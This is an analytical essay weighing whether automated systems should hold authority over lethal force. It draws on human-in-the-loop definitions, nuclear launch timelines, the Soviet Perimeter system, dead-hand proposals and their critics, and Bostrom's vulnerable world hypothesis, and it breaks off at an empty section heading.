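# Should an automated system hold central authority over lethal responses to emerging threats?

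## What it means to give a machine authority over lethal force

Some weapons kill without anyone approving the particular act. Naval mines, which have existed for centuries, explode when a ship sets them off, and for decades warships have carried radar-guided guns that can fire on incoming missiles by themselves. Letting an AI or other automated system order lethal force in an emergency would be a much larger step, particularly if it could make decisions that lead to the loss of a city or start a nuclear exchange. The proposal matters most for emerging threats, which are inferred from signs before any attack has landed. The response to such a threat rests on a prediction that may be wrong.

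In a hypothetical case, sensors report with 90% confidence that someone has released an engineered pathogen in a city of one million people. The only way to contain it is to kill everyone in the city immediately, before anyone can carry the infection out. There is a 10% chance that nobody released anything, in which case a million people would die for no reason. If the report is right and nobody acts, the pathogen will escape and the death toll may be many times higher. The assumptions that killing would work and that nothing milder would are both open to serious doubt, but granting them for now makes it easier to examine who decides.

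Authority over lethal force could belong to a head of government with a few advisers on the telephone, a general who received permission in advance, or a committee whose members must all agree. It could also belong to software that reads the sensors and sends the order itself.

When software is in charge, people still make the choice, but they make it much earlier. Engineers and officials decided that 90% was enough to act on and, say, 85% was not, without knowing which city would be involved or what else would be happening that day. A president who sees the same figure can ask whether a laboratory accident might explain the reading, or whether the police have already closed the roads. She can also simply refuse to act. Software can run checks too, quite possibly more of them and faster, but the people who built and approved it decide beforehand what counts as a reason to hold back, and they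 may be asleep or retired when the emergency comes.

### Three questions in one

Arguments about cases like this tend to mix up three things that can vary independently: how much of the decision software makes, how widely authority is shared, and how large and reversible the harm is.

Automating a decision does not necessarily centralize authority over it. Suppose twelve ministers agree unanimously on a rule for the city case, vote every month to renew it, and leave software to apply it. The decision on the day is entirely automatic, but no single person controls it. Or suppose three agencies each build their own detection system, and the systems act as a committee, with an order going out only when all three agree. Conversely, a ruler who decides alone, on a hunch, holds all the authority without automating anything. The American president's sole power to order a nuclear launch is the best-known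 real example of one person in that position.

The harm can also vary independently. With the same sensors, the same 90% threshold and the software still in sole charge, the system could close the roads and the airport for two days instead of killing anyone. A false alarm would then give a million people a miserable weekend, and the government could lift the order as soon as the laboratory results came back. Many people who would refuse the lethal version could accept this one.

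Whether a machine makes the decision, how concentrated the power is, and whether the harm can be undone are separate concerns, and a remedy for one does little for the others. Someone who says that no machine should be able to destroy a city might be worried about machines, or about anyone having that power. Requiring three systems to agree spreads the authority around but leaves no person in the decision. Giving one official a veto puts a person back in, but then a great deal depends on that official. Under either arrangement, a million deaths would still be irreversible.

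### Authority, support and the loop

Decision authority is the power to issue an order that people or machines will carry out without further approval. Decision support is software that detects, ranks or recommends while a person keeps that authority. In the city case, the 90% figure is decision support if a president makes the choice, even though it is most of the information she has.

The line between a machine that advises and one that decides is less clear than it looks. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that leaders may not know that AI has shaped the information they see. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, adds that crisis pressure strengthens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International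 Studies, a Washington think tank, goes further. It counts the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right, alongside the drone that delivers the explosive. This seems right for software whose output triggers a strike. It is harder to apply to a program that only displays a number, though that number can be very hard to resist for someone with two minutes to decide.

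Predelegation is permission given in advance for a person or system to act when stated conditions are met. A government might tell an air-defence commander that he may fire if he cannot reach a minister in time. Putting software in charge of the city case is also predelegation. But the commander can notice that something is wrong even when the stated conditions are met. Whether software could do the same depends on how its makers built it.

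People usually describe the human role in terms of a "loop". A person is in the loop if she must approve each action, on the loop if she can stop an action under way, and out of the loop if she has no part once the system is running. The main American policy text uses slightly different categories. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) governs how the US military develops and uses autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Its glossary defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator can override, so the category covers systems with a person on the loop as well as systems without one. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which is roughly what people mean by having a human in the loop.

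The glossary also defines target selection narrowly. An operator who picks a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a target, but one who picks a model of tank, wherever it turns up, has only chosen a general class. In the city case, likewise, officials who approve a rule for "any city where the sensors pass 90%" have only described a class of cities. The software alone selects this particular city on the day.

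Being on the loop also gives a human little control when there is little time to intervene before the damage is done. The Department of Defense defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". That makes sense for a gun that fires in bursts, but much less for an act that does all its damage at once, or for a ballistic missile, which nobody can call back after launch. If the supervisor of the city system has ten seconds before an irreversible strike, she is for practical purposes out of the loop, even if she is nominally on it.

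American policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often say it does (Horowitz, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate can differ from weapon to weapon. Many governments and campaigners prefer the stricter standard of meaningful human control. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes the new text as foreseeing "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, humans initiate actions at present. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational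 decisions. The two statements are compatible because the passage concerns the future of targeting and the official was describing current practice, but current practice is easier to change than a rule.

The definitions may not last. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) complained in July that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. About six weeks later, a United Nations expert group settled on a description: a system that can identify, select and engage a target with force without intervention by its operator. That description leaves out programs that order people to do the killing, so it would not cover the program in the city case if its orders went to a bomber crew.

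### From a ship's gun to nuclear retaliation

Real decisions of this kind range from the routine to the almost unthinkable. Looking at similar cases first makes it easier to see what is peculiar about the city case.

A missile skimming the waves comes over a warship's radar horizon at perhaps 25 kilometres. At 300 metres a second, it arrives in under a minute and a half. The ship's last-ditch gun, such as the American Phalanx, reaches only a couple of kilometres, so it has six or seven seconds to stop the missile, too little time for anyone to approve individual shots. The crew therefore decides when to switch the gun to automatic. The gun then finds, tracks and fires at whatever meets its criteria, and an operator can stop it. An error might kill the crew of a friendly aircraft, which would be terrible, but the loss would be limited to a few people.

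Navies accept this, and the rules allow it. Under the directive, a new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The Department of Defense waives that review for supervised systems that defend crewed ships and occupied bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as the systems target equipment, not people. Weapons covered by the waiver still need testing and legal review. The 2012 version had a similar allowance, which expressly ruled out "selecting humans as targets".

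The need for speed is only part of why automatic fire works for a ship's defensive gun. The gun covers a small area of air around the ship, its target is an object coming straight in, and the people it protects are the ones who turned it on. If a short deadline were enough, it would also justify automatic fire in a city, where none of these other conditions holds.

The decision to shoot down a hijacked airliner has to be made in minutes. On 11 September 2001, American air defenders had nine minutes' notice of the first hijacked aircraft before it hit, the longest warning they got for any of the four. Where the law allows a shoot-down, a head of government, a minister, or a senior commander with predelegated authority makes the decision, and a fighter pilot has to carry it out. Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that would have permitted shooting down a plane with innocent people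 aboard. A shoot-down would be a mistake if the apparent hijacking was a broken radio or the passengers were about to retake the cockpit, and it would kill everyone on the aircraft, perhaps a couple of hundred people.

It would not be hard to write software that recognises an aircraft that has left its route, stopped answering and turned towards a capital. People should stay involved in the decision to shoot it down because this pattern can have innocent explanations and the passengers have done nothing to make themselves targets. An intercepting pilot also helps somewhat, because they can fly alongside and look.

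In the city case, nobody currently has the job of making the decision. A government facing it would presumably refer it to its head, who would have to improvise. The case stipulates almost no time to decide. Acting on a false alarm could kill up to a million people, compared with a couple of hundred on the airliner. Missing a real release could kill even more, so refusing to decide is not a safe option. As with the airliner's passengers, the dead would be people the decision-maker is supposed to protect.

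**Nuclear retaliation.** In the United States, the president decides whether to retaliate, relying on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and equipment that warn of attack and carry launch orders. Shanahan notes that leaders may have days or weeks in some scenarios but "mere minutes" under launch on warning, which means ordering retaliation when sensors report incoming missiles, before any has exploded. Launch on warning, like the strike on the city, responds to a prediction rather than to an attack that has already landed. If the prediction is a false alarm, the "retaliation" is the first strike of a nuclear war that would likely kill millions on each side.

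Nuclear launch is also the least tidy of the four decisions. Shanahan describes it as the end of a long process that draws on many interdependent systems. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. Writing in September 2025, he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or into the formal launch decision. He thought automated launch authority was the gravest danger, but well understood and relatively easy to forbid. He also worried about errors that enter through sensors, intelligence tools and other software at the edges, because they are harder to see. If he is right, a rule that only a human may order a launch would settle who holds decision authority but leave much of the machine's influence in place.

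The possible loss grows from a handful of people with the gun to millions with the missiles, but the time available does not shrink in proportion. The gun has the shortest deadline and is the one that states have automated. So far, governments have handed over decisions where the deadline is too short for a person to decide and the harm from a mistake is tolerable. In the city case, they would be handing over a decision with an equally short deadline, but a mistake would kill a million people.

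The people in the city would have to trust the system because they could not contest its decision in time. Most official decisions that can ruin a life can be challenged in some way. A defendant can appeal, a patient can ask for another opinion, and voters can throw a government out. The people in the city cannot inspect the software, question the 90%, or report that the sensor on their street is faulty. An inquiry afterwards might punish someone, but it would not protect them. Their protection therefore depends on who built the system, what safeguards the builders included, and whether anyone kept checking that it still worked. There is some reason to worry about the checking. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the audit body of the US Congress, of ten officials who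 were building military AI tools, including systems that identify targets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects in use, though Pentagon guidelines encourage it, and four said their project's requirements did not line up with those guidelines. Ten officials are a small sample from more than 300 projects, and some of the work was at an early stage. Still, these officials were far better placed than the city's residents would be to know whether anyone was checking the system.

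## The case from speed, survival and credible retaliation

The most developed argument for letting a machine order killing comes from nuclear strategy. Very few strategists recommend full automation, but the reasoning is serious, and the Soviet Union built a system that went most of the way. It has four premises:

1. The time between the warning of a nuclear attack and the first explosions is short and shrinking, so people may soon be unable to decide within it.
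2. A surprise attack could kill the leaders who may order retaliation, or cut them off from their forces.
3. A threat to retaliate deters only if the attacker expects the other side to carry it out.
4. A machine can guarantee retaliation, whatever has happened to the leaders and however they feel on the day.

If all four are true, a state that wants to prevent a nuclear attack should let a machine order the response.

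The shortage of time is the only part of this argument that applies to the city case. Nobody can deter a pathogen, and destroying the city would hardly punish whoever released it.

Short warning times and vulnerable leaders also call for different machines. A machine built for short warning times has to launch on warning, with no person involved. One built for the possibility that the leaders may be dead can wait until bombs have exploded and nobody in the capital answers. This second design, known as a "dead hand", is less dangerous because a faulty sensor can report a missile that does not exist much more easily than several sensors can report a nuclear explosion that never happened.

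### The minutes available

A missile from Russian territory would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). Analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a timeline for the American response to a Russian missile attack. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines within a minute of launch. By minute 4, warning crews have to state how confident they are that an attack is under way. Officers then spend up to five minutes reaching the president and whichever advisers they can find, and the head of Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, briefs them for about a minute. The president can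 deliberate from roughly minute 10 to minute 17. The launch order goes out by minute 20, and American missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27. The first Russian warheads explode between minutes 27 and 30.

This schedule has almost no slack. A submarine-launched missile with a 15-minute flight would land while the president was still deliberating. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), ground radars can confirm the satellites' report only about ten minutes after launch. A person or computer that acted sooner would therefore be relying on a single kind of sensor.

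It is less clear that the time to decide is shrinking. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), an article on the website of the US Air Force's Air University, the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that it was. They pointed to stealthy cruise missiles, Russian gliders that manoeuvre in flight, and hypersonic cruise missiles, which one engineer thought might strike six minutes after launch. They said a president would have "at most, six minutes" to decide.

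O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disagreed with this view of the weapons. He wrote that over a long route a hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more time, although they will not know where it is going. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo could destroy a port, but it could not reach Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast have been a real danger to Washington for decades. O'Brien makes a good case that the newest weapons matter less than they seem to, but leaders already had little time to respond before these weapons appeared, and they still do.

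Faster software would not help against some of these weapons, because it would have no warning to respond to. Blair expects stealthy cruise missiles launched near the coast to escape detection for their whole flight.

The deadline exists largely because of the missiles in silos. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* (2017) traces it to a Cold War plan to launch land-based missiles before an attack could destroy them. Submarines start firing later, at minute 35 to 40 in Blair's timeline, after the first warheads have landed. The president can also hold off on launching and wait to see what happens. A declassified critique from the Carter administration, held at the National Security Archive, accepted that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but argued that policy should not force him to.

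### Commitment and the doomsday machine

Suppose a nuclear attack has destroyed half a country, and its president is still alive. Retaliation would kill millions of people on the other side without bringing back anyone at home, and it might provoke a second attack, so a humane president could well decide against it. But an attacker who foresaw that decision would have less reason to hold back. A leader who wants the threat of retaliation to be believed therefore has a reason to give up the ability to call it off.

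The economist Thomas Schelling did much to develop this logic. One of his examples was the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window leaves the other as the only one who can prevent the crash. In another of his examples, two climbers are roped together. Neither can convincingly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where a slip would kill them both. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, extend the reasoning to automated launch. A computer will not take into account that retaliation is pointless unless someone has programmed it to, so handing it the decision is much like throwing out the steering wheel.

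In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined an extreme form of automated retaliation. A device that could destroy all human life would be buried deep underground and connected to a computer. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set it off, and nobody could stop it. Kahn thought this doomsday machine would have most of the qualities strategists want in a deterrent, because it would be terrifying, certain and easy to understand. He rejected it because a failure would kill everyone and leave no chance to intervene. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union's doomsday machine fails to deter an attack because the Soviets have not yet announced it.

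A simple inequality captures the argument. Let q be the chance of retaliation as the attacker sees it, C the cost that retaliation would impose on the attacker, and B the attacker's gain from striking. Deterrence holds when

q × C > B.

The chance of retaliation, q, has to be greater than the attacker's gain, B, divided by the cost of retaliation to the attacker, C. If an attacker values the gain at 50 and the cost at 1,000, any chance above 5% is enough to deter the attack.

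This weakens the case for certain retaliation. When retaliation would destroy the attacker's own cities, C is so large that even a modest chance of it should deter an attack. With the numbers above, raising q from 60% to 100% makes no difference, because 60% is already twelve times the chance needed. Automation would matter if a first strike could bring q below 5%, or if B were very large, for instance because the attacker believed he was about to be attacked and hoped to prevent it. If avoiding that attack made B worth 900, q would have to be above 90%, and a guarantee of retaliation would start to look valuable.

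The inequality assumes that the attacker weighs costs and benefits. In Schelling's example, throwing out the steering wheel works only if the other driver can still steer. If two rival states both automate retaliation, neither can back down, and a mistake by either system could destroy them both.

### What a small yearly risk adds up to

A machine that reliably retaliates may also "retaliate" against an attack that never happened. Let a be the extra chance, in any one year, that automation starts a nuclear war by accident. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − a, and the chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − a)^T. The chance of at least one accident in that time is therefore

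1 − (1 − a)^T.

If a, the annual chance of an accident, is 0.1%, the chance of at least one accident over 50 years is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. If two rivals each run a system like this and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one accident is about 9.5%.

The 0.1% is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real figure. The calculation also assumes that every year is equally dangerous. Leaders might switch the system on only in a crisis, which would leave fewer days on which it could fail. But those would be the days when forces were moving, people were jamming signals, and the sensors were least reliable.

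Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much danger automation removes. Suppose the chance of a deliberate nuclear attack is 0.05% a year without automation, and automation itself adds a 0.1% yearly chance of war. Even if automation prevented every deliberate attack, the country's yearly risk of war would double from 0.05% to 0.1%. If the two wars would be equally bad, automation helps only when it reduces the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than the risk it adds. Lowther and McGiffin estimate neither number. Both would be hard to estimate, but without some estimate we can't say that the guarantee is worth having.

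In principle, a could even be negative. A leader who is sure that retaliation will happen anyway has less reason to fire at the first warning, so an automatic backup might prevent more accidental wars than it causes. One of the Soviet system's engineers defended it with this argument.

### Perimeter, the Soviet dead hand

In the 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that accurate new American submarine missiles could kill them within minutes. Their answer was Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, and later researchers have described roughly the following sequence:

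1. A senior official switches the system on during a crisis. The rest of the time it is semi-dormant.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions.
3. If the readings indicate an explosion, the system checks its communication links to the General Staff, the military high command.
4. If the links still work and no further signs of attack appear for a period of perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, the system shuts down, because officials who can order a counterattack are presumably alive.
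5. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to the duty crew in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
6. If the crew decides to launch, small command rockets fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining nuclear forces.

Once switched on, Perimeter only monitors its sensors until a bomb has exploded, so it does not launch on warning. Yarynich saw it as protection against hasty decisions. A leader warned of incoming missiles could turn Perimeter on and wait, knowing that his death would not prevent retaliation. This is a good argument for a dead hand, although it depends on a frightened leader trusting the system enough to wait. It also helps explain why Moscow did not advertise Perimeter as a doomsday machine. An unannounced system can still reassure the leaders who own it, even though it does little to change an attacker's estimate of q.

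People in a position to know have disagreed about whether a human has to act at the fifth and sixth steps. In interviews in the early 1990s, Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, described a system that would launch every missile automatically on a signal from the sensors. Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the chief of the General Staff, said the military had considered an automatic trigger but rejected it as too dangerous. Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party defence official, said the system was working by the early 1980s but was not completely automatic. Viktor Surikov, who had worked at a missile research institute, said engineers designed an automatic version but Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev rejected it on Korobushin's advice, which is hard to reconcile with Korobushin's own account.

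Later research mostly supports the view that people had a role in Perimeter's launch decision, at least for the Soviet period. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, describes three duty officers in a globe-shaped bunker who would have to decide whether to launch. The nuclear researcher Pavel Podvig says that a launch needs human input. Blair described the system as automated in 1993 but was calling it "semi-automatic" by 2007. A former commander of Russia's rocket forces has since said that Perimeter has been improved, and outsiders cannot easily check what changed.

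If the crew was there, then the closest thing to a doomsday machine that any state has built still left the final decision to people, in this case junior officers. That is only limited reassurance, because the officers would be underground, with instruments indicating that nuclear weapons had hit their country and that nobody in Moscow was answering. They could refuse to launch, but almost everything they knew would push them towards it.

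### The American proposal and its critics

In a 2019 article, Lowther and McGiffin considered three ways for the United States to deal with shorter warning times without relying on AI. The country could build forces that would survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on trucks and trains. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing to strike. Or it could place missiles close to Russia or China, so that their leaders would also have only minutes to respond and might prefer to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin saw serious drawbacks in all three. Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and direct the forces.

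They were less certain than the article's title suggests. They conceded that AI had failed in many ways and that software cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, as it had learned the board game Go. They wrote that their main concern was the shrinking decision time, and that the country's choice of remedy mattered less.

Five years later, they made a more definite proposal in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (War on the Rocks, 2024). Each new president would sit down with advisers in peacetime, work through possible attacks and choose a response to each. The system would have two modes. In manual mode, software would process warnings faster and show the president the response closest to his earlier choice. In automatic mode, the system would match the incoming attack to a scenario and itself authorise the response. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and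 tell the adversary he had done so.

Lowther and McGiffin say that this avoids giving AI decision-making authority, because the president has made the choices in advance. That is true of manual mode, which is decision support, but automatic mode does give the system decision authority. As with the rule in the city case, the president would have chosen a response only to a type of attack. The software would decide whether an attack was happening and whether it was of that type. Automatic mode would also respond to incoming weapons before any had exploded, so it would be riskier than the Soviet dead hand that inspired its name.

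One proposed safeguard requires several algorithms of different designs to agree before data moves forward, and brings in a human if they disagree. This would catch some errors. But if the president has just been killed, there may be no authorised human to ask, and if he is alive, asking him brings back the delay that automation was meant to remove.

Their argument about preparation is stronger. Presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president could face the decision for the first time during a real attack. But manual mode would address that problem, and so would getting presidents to attend the exercises.

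The most important objection to the proposal is that the United States can already retaliate after a first strike. O'Brien points out that some of its ballistic missile submarines are always at sea. An attacker could destroy Washington, every silo and every bomber base and still face them. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) also judged American nuclear forces highly survivable, and found that survivable forces make it less urgent to respond before an attack lands. In the inequality, q is probably already far above the level needed to deter an attack.

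Submarines may not always be so safe. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a recorded discussion, raises the possibility that future AI could make the oceans "transparent" by finding submarines that are now hidden. The discussion also includes the claim that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. Whether or not that is right about Russia, the value of a dead hand depends on how exposed a country's leaders and weapons are.

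A submarine protects the missiles but not the person who orders their launch. This is the more immediate difficulty, and the strongest remaining argument for a dead hand. Chambers and colleagues say that the possibility of losing contact with the forces puts pressure on a president to launch early. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* calls the American command network acutely vulnerable.

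But some ways of dealing with this problem keep people in charge. The United States has airborne command posts that can take over from centres on the ground, and aircraft that can pass a president's order to submarines. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft, or sealed letters of instruction aboard submarines. A government can also delegate authority to commanders in advance. These measures might fail, but so might a machine, which would depend on sensors and communication links that an enemy would try to destroy or deceive. O'Brien notes that a Go-playing program always has the position of every stone, while a computer in the middle of a war would have incomplete information. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that there is no data from real nuclear wars on which to train such a machine.

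Even when speed is the problem, detection causes little of the delay. In Blair's timeline, satellite detection takes about a minute, the president's deliberation takes seven, and sending the order takes about three. Better software could shorten the time needed to reach and brief the president, leaving more for deliberation. Full automation would save much more time, but mainly by removing the stage at which someone asks what the attack is for and whether to respond. O'Brien proposes using AI to help people make the decision while leaving it in their hands.

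Another answer is to remove the deadline. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* favours moving away from plans that call for prompt retaliation. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2024 that critics of those plans point to false warnings of attack the United States has received. Chambers and colleagues wanted to keep the option of a quick launch, because it complicates an enemy's planning and might be useful in an extreme case. Losing that option would be a real disadvantage, but if the main reason for hurrying is to save missiles in silos, accepting the loss of some of them seems better than letting software decide whether a nuclear war has begun.

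### Do automated threats work?

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to test whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. Participants read that it was 2030 and Russia had invaded Estonia, a member of NATO. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, but did not mention nuclear weapons. In the second, he promised to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning. Some participants read that Putin would give the order, and others that an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the NATO action.

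The first study recruited 800 members of the public, about 400 for each kind of explicit threat. With an explicit threat of either kind, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%. The second study dropped sentences stressing that Putin, or a computer, would make the final decision, which made the two threats more alike. The third used this milder wording with 117 members of Parliament, each of whom saw both explicit threats.

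The effects of automation itself were less consistent. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under Putin's control.

| Study | Participants | Perceived chance of nuclear use | Support for crossing the line | Perceived risk of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (September 2023) | 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
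| 2 (February 2024) | About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
| 3 (October 2024) | 117 members of Parliament | No significant difference | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

The politicians' answers matter most, since politicians are closest to the people who would make the decision. They put the chance of nuclear use at almost the same level under Putin's control (38.5%) and under automation (39.1%), yet they were more willing to back down from the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test either.

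The scenario also made the threat unusually easy to believe by stating that British and American intelligence had confirmed the automated system was on. A real government would struggle to prove that its system was on. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) points out that no state is likely to share the source code, and that a state might claim to have automated its weapons when it had not. It argues that a bluff could still work, since even a modest chance that the claim is true might worry an opponent.

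These experiments do not show that a dead hand would deter a nuclear attack, because they tested a different kind of threat. Lowther and McGiffin want a threat to retaliate against such an attack. In the experiments, Russia made a coercive threat to use nuclear weapons first, in order to protect a conquest.

Automation probably has more to offer for coercion than for deterring a nuclear attack. Most people already believe that a country would retaliate after a nuclear attack, so a machine can add only limited credibility. It is much harder to believe that a leader would risk his own country's destruction by starting a nuclear war over Estonia, so giving up control might make a difference there. Errors would also be easiest to make in that case, because the system in the scenario would respond to ordinary missiles and aircraft, and one mistaken sensor reading during a conventional war could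 set off a nuclear one. Schwartz and Horowitz advise NATO countries against automating launch themselves. For nuclear-armed states that might face such threats, they recommend forces that can survive a first strike.

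## The case from preventing catastrophic new threats

Deterrence does not work on people who are willing to die in an attack. If a new technology allowed a few such people to kill millions, a government would have to stop them before they acted, perhaps at very short notice. This argument is closer to the city case than the argument from deterrence is. It also gives whoever decides a harder task, because predicting an attack is harder than responding to one.

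### Pre-emption, prevention and the Caroline

Pre-emption means using force against an attack that is about to begin, such as bombing a rival's aircraft as crews load them for a raid, while prevention means using force against an attack that might come later. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor was preventive, since the reactor was not yet running and Iraq had no nuclear weapon. The 2003 invasion of Iraq was also largely preventive, and the weapons stockpiles that American and British leaders had warned about did not exist.

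Lawyers often judge this kind of force by a test from a dispute over the Caroline, an American ship that Canadian rebels were using in 1837 to carry ammunition into Canada. Opinio Juris' *The Other Carolines* (2020) recounts that British forces burned the ship and killed two men. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". His letter, excerpted in Squire Law Library's *A Return to the Caroline Correspondence, 1838–1842* (2017), also required Britain to show that its forces had done nothing excessive.

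*The Law of the Day*, an account of the dispute, divides Webster's formula into necessity, proportionality and imminence. A definition quoted in the legal magazine JUSTICE (2026) has only two conditions, necessity and proportionality, and treats an imminent attack as one of the situations in which force may be necessary. If imminence is a separate requirement, a government facing an emerging threat has to wait until the attack is close, but if it is only evidence of necessity, the government could argue that a distant threat qualifies because today is the last chance to stop it.

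The test has proved flexible. According to Opinio Juris, people have cited it both to condemn Germany's invasion of Norway and to justify expansive views of self-defence in the War on Terror. It is also unclear whether the British raid would have passed. *The Merits of the Case* quotes a historian who thought it hardly did, and an English lawyer who argued in 1842 that the ship was supplying rebels who fired on the frontier day and night.

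When Webster wrote "no moment for deliberation", he was asking whether events had left anyone time to think. A government that installs a system which fires within a second has removed that time itself, so the phrase does not favour a fast machine. Webster's test covers force on another country's territory. It would not strictly apply to a state that destroyed its own city, but the same questions about necessity would arise.

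The earlier a government acts, the more it has to predict. A government that bombs a loaded aircraft is mainly predicting that the aircraft will take off and attack. If it bombs a reactor, it is predicting that the rival will finish a weapon, that the rival will use it, that nothing else would have stopped the rival, and that the bombing will do more than delay the rival. If each of these is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8^4, or about 41%.

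A great advantage of acting early is that milder measures are still available. An inspector can close a suspicious laboratory months before anyone could release anything from it, and reopen it if the suspicion was wrong. Early inspections are therefore easier to justify than early killing when predictions are weak.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the best-known argument that new technology may require drastic preventive power. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

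His main example is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose physicists in the 1930s had discovered that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass were enough to make one. Governments could not have kept the secret for long, because other scientists would have made the same discovery, and they could not have confiscated all the glass. Sooner or later, some of the people who wanted to destroy a city would have done it.

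The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

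- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- No institution can reliably solve global problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have widely varying motives, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability, which call for different remedies.

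| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Easy nukes | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful states gain strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate | Global governance |
| 2b | Huge numbers of people each gain by doing a little damage | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide | Global governance |
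| 0 | People use a technology in good faith without knowing that it is catastrophic | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution beforehand, which may not be enough |

The city case belongs to Type 1. Bostrom imagines a pathogen that five moderately skilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions after a single release. He thinks civilisation would probably not last more than a few years if making such a pathogen were possible and nothing else changed.

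He sees limits in two responses that would leave the default condition's policing and governance unchanged. Stopping technological development altogether would be unrealistic and ruinous, although giving up particularly dangerous lines of research could make sense. Changing people's motives would rarely be enough, because a few destructive people would remain. He argues that a general solution would need both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.

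### The freedom tag

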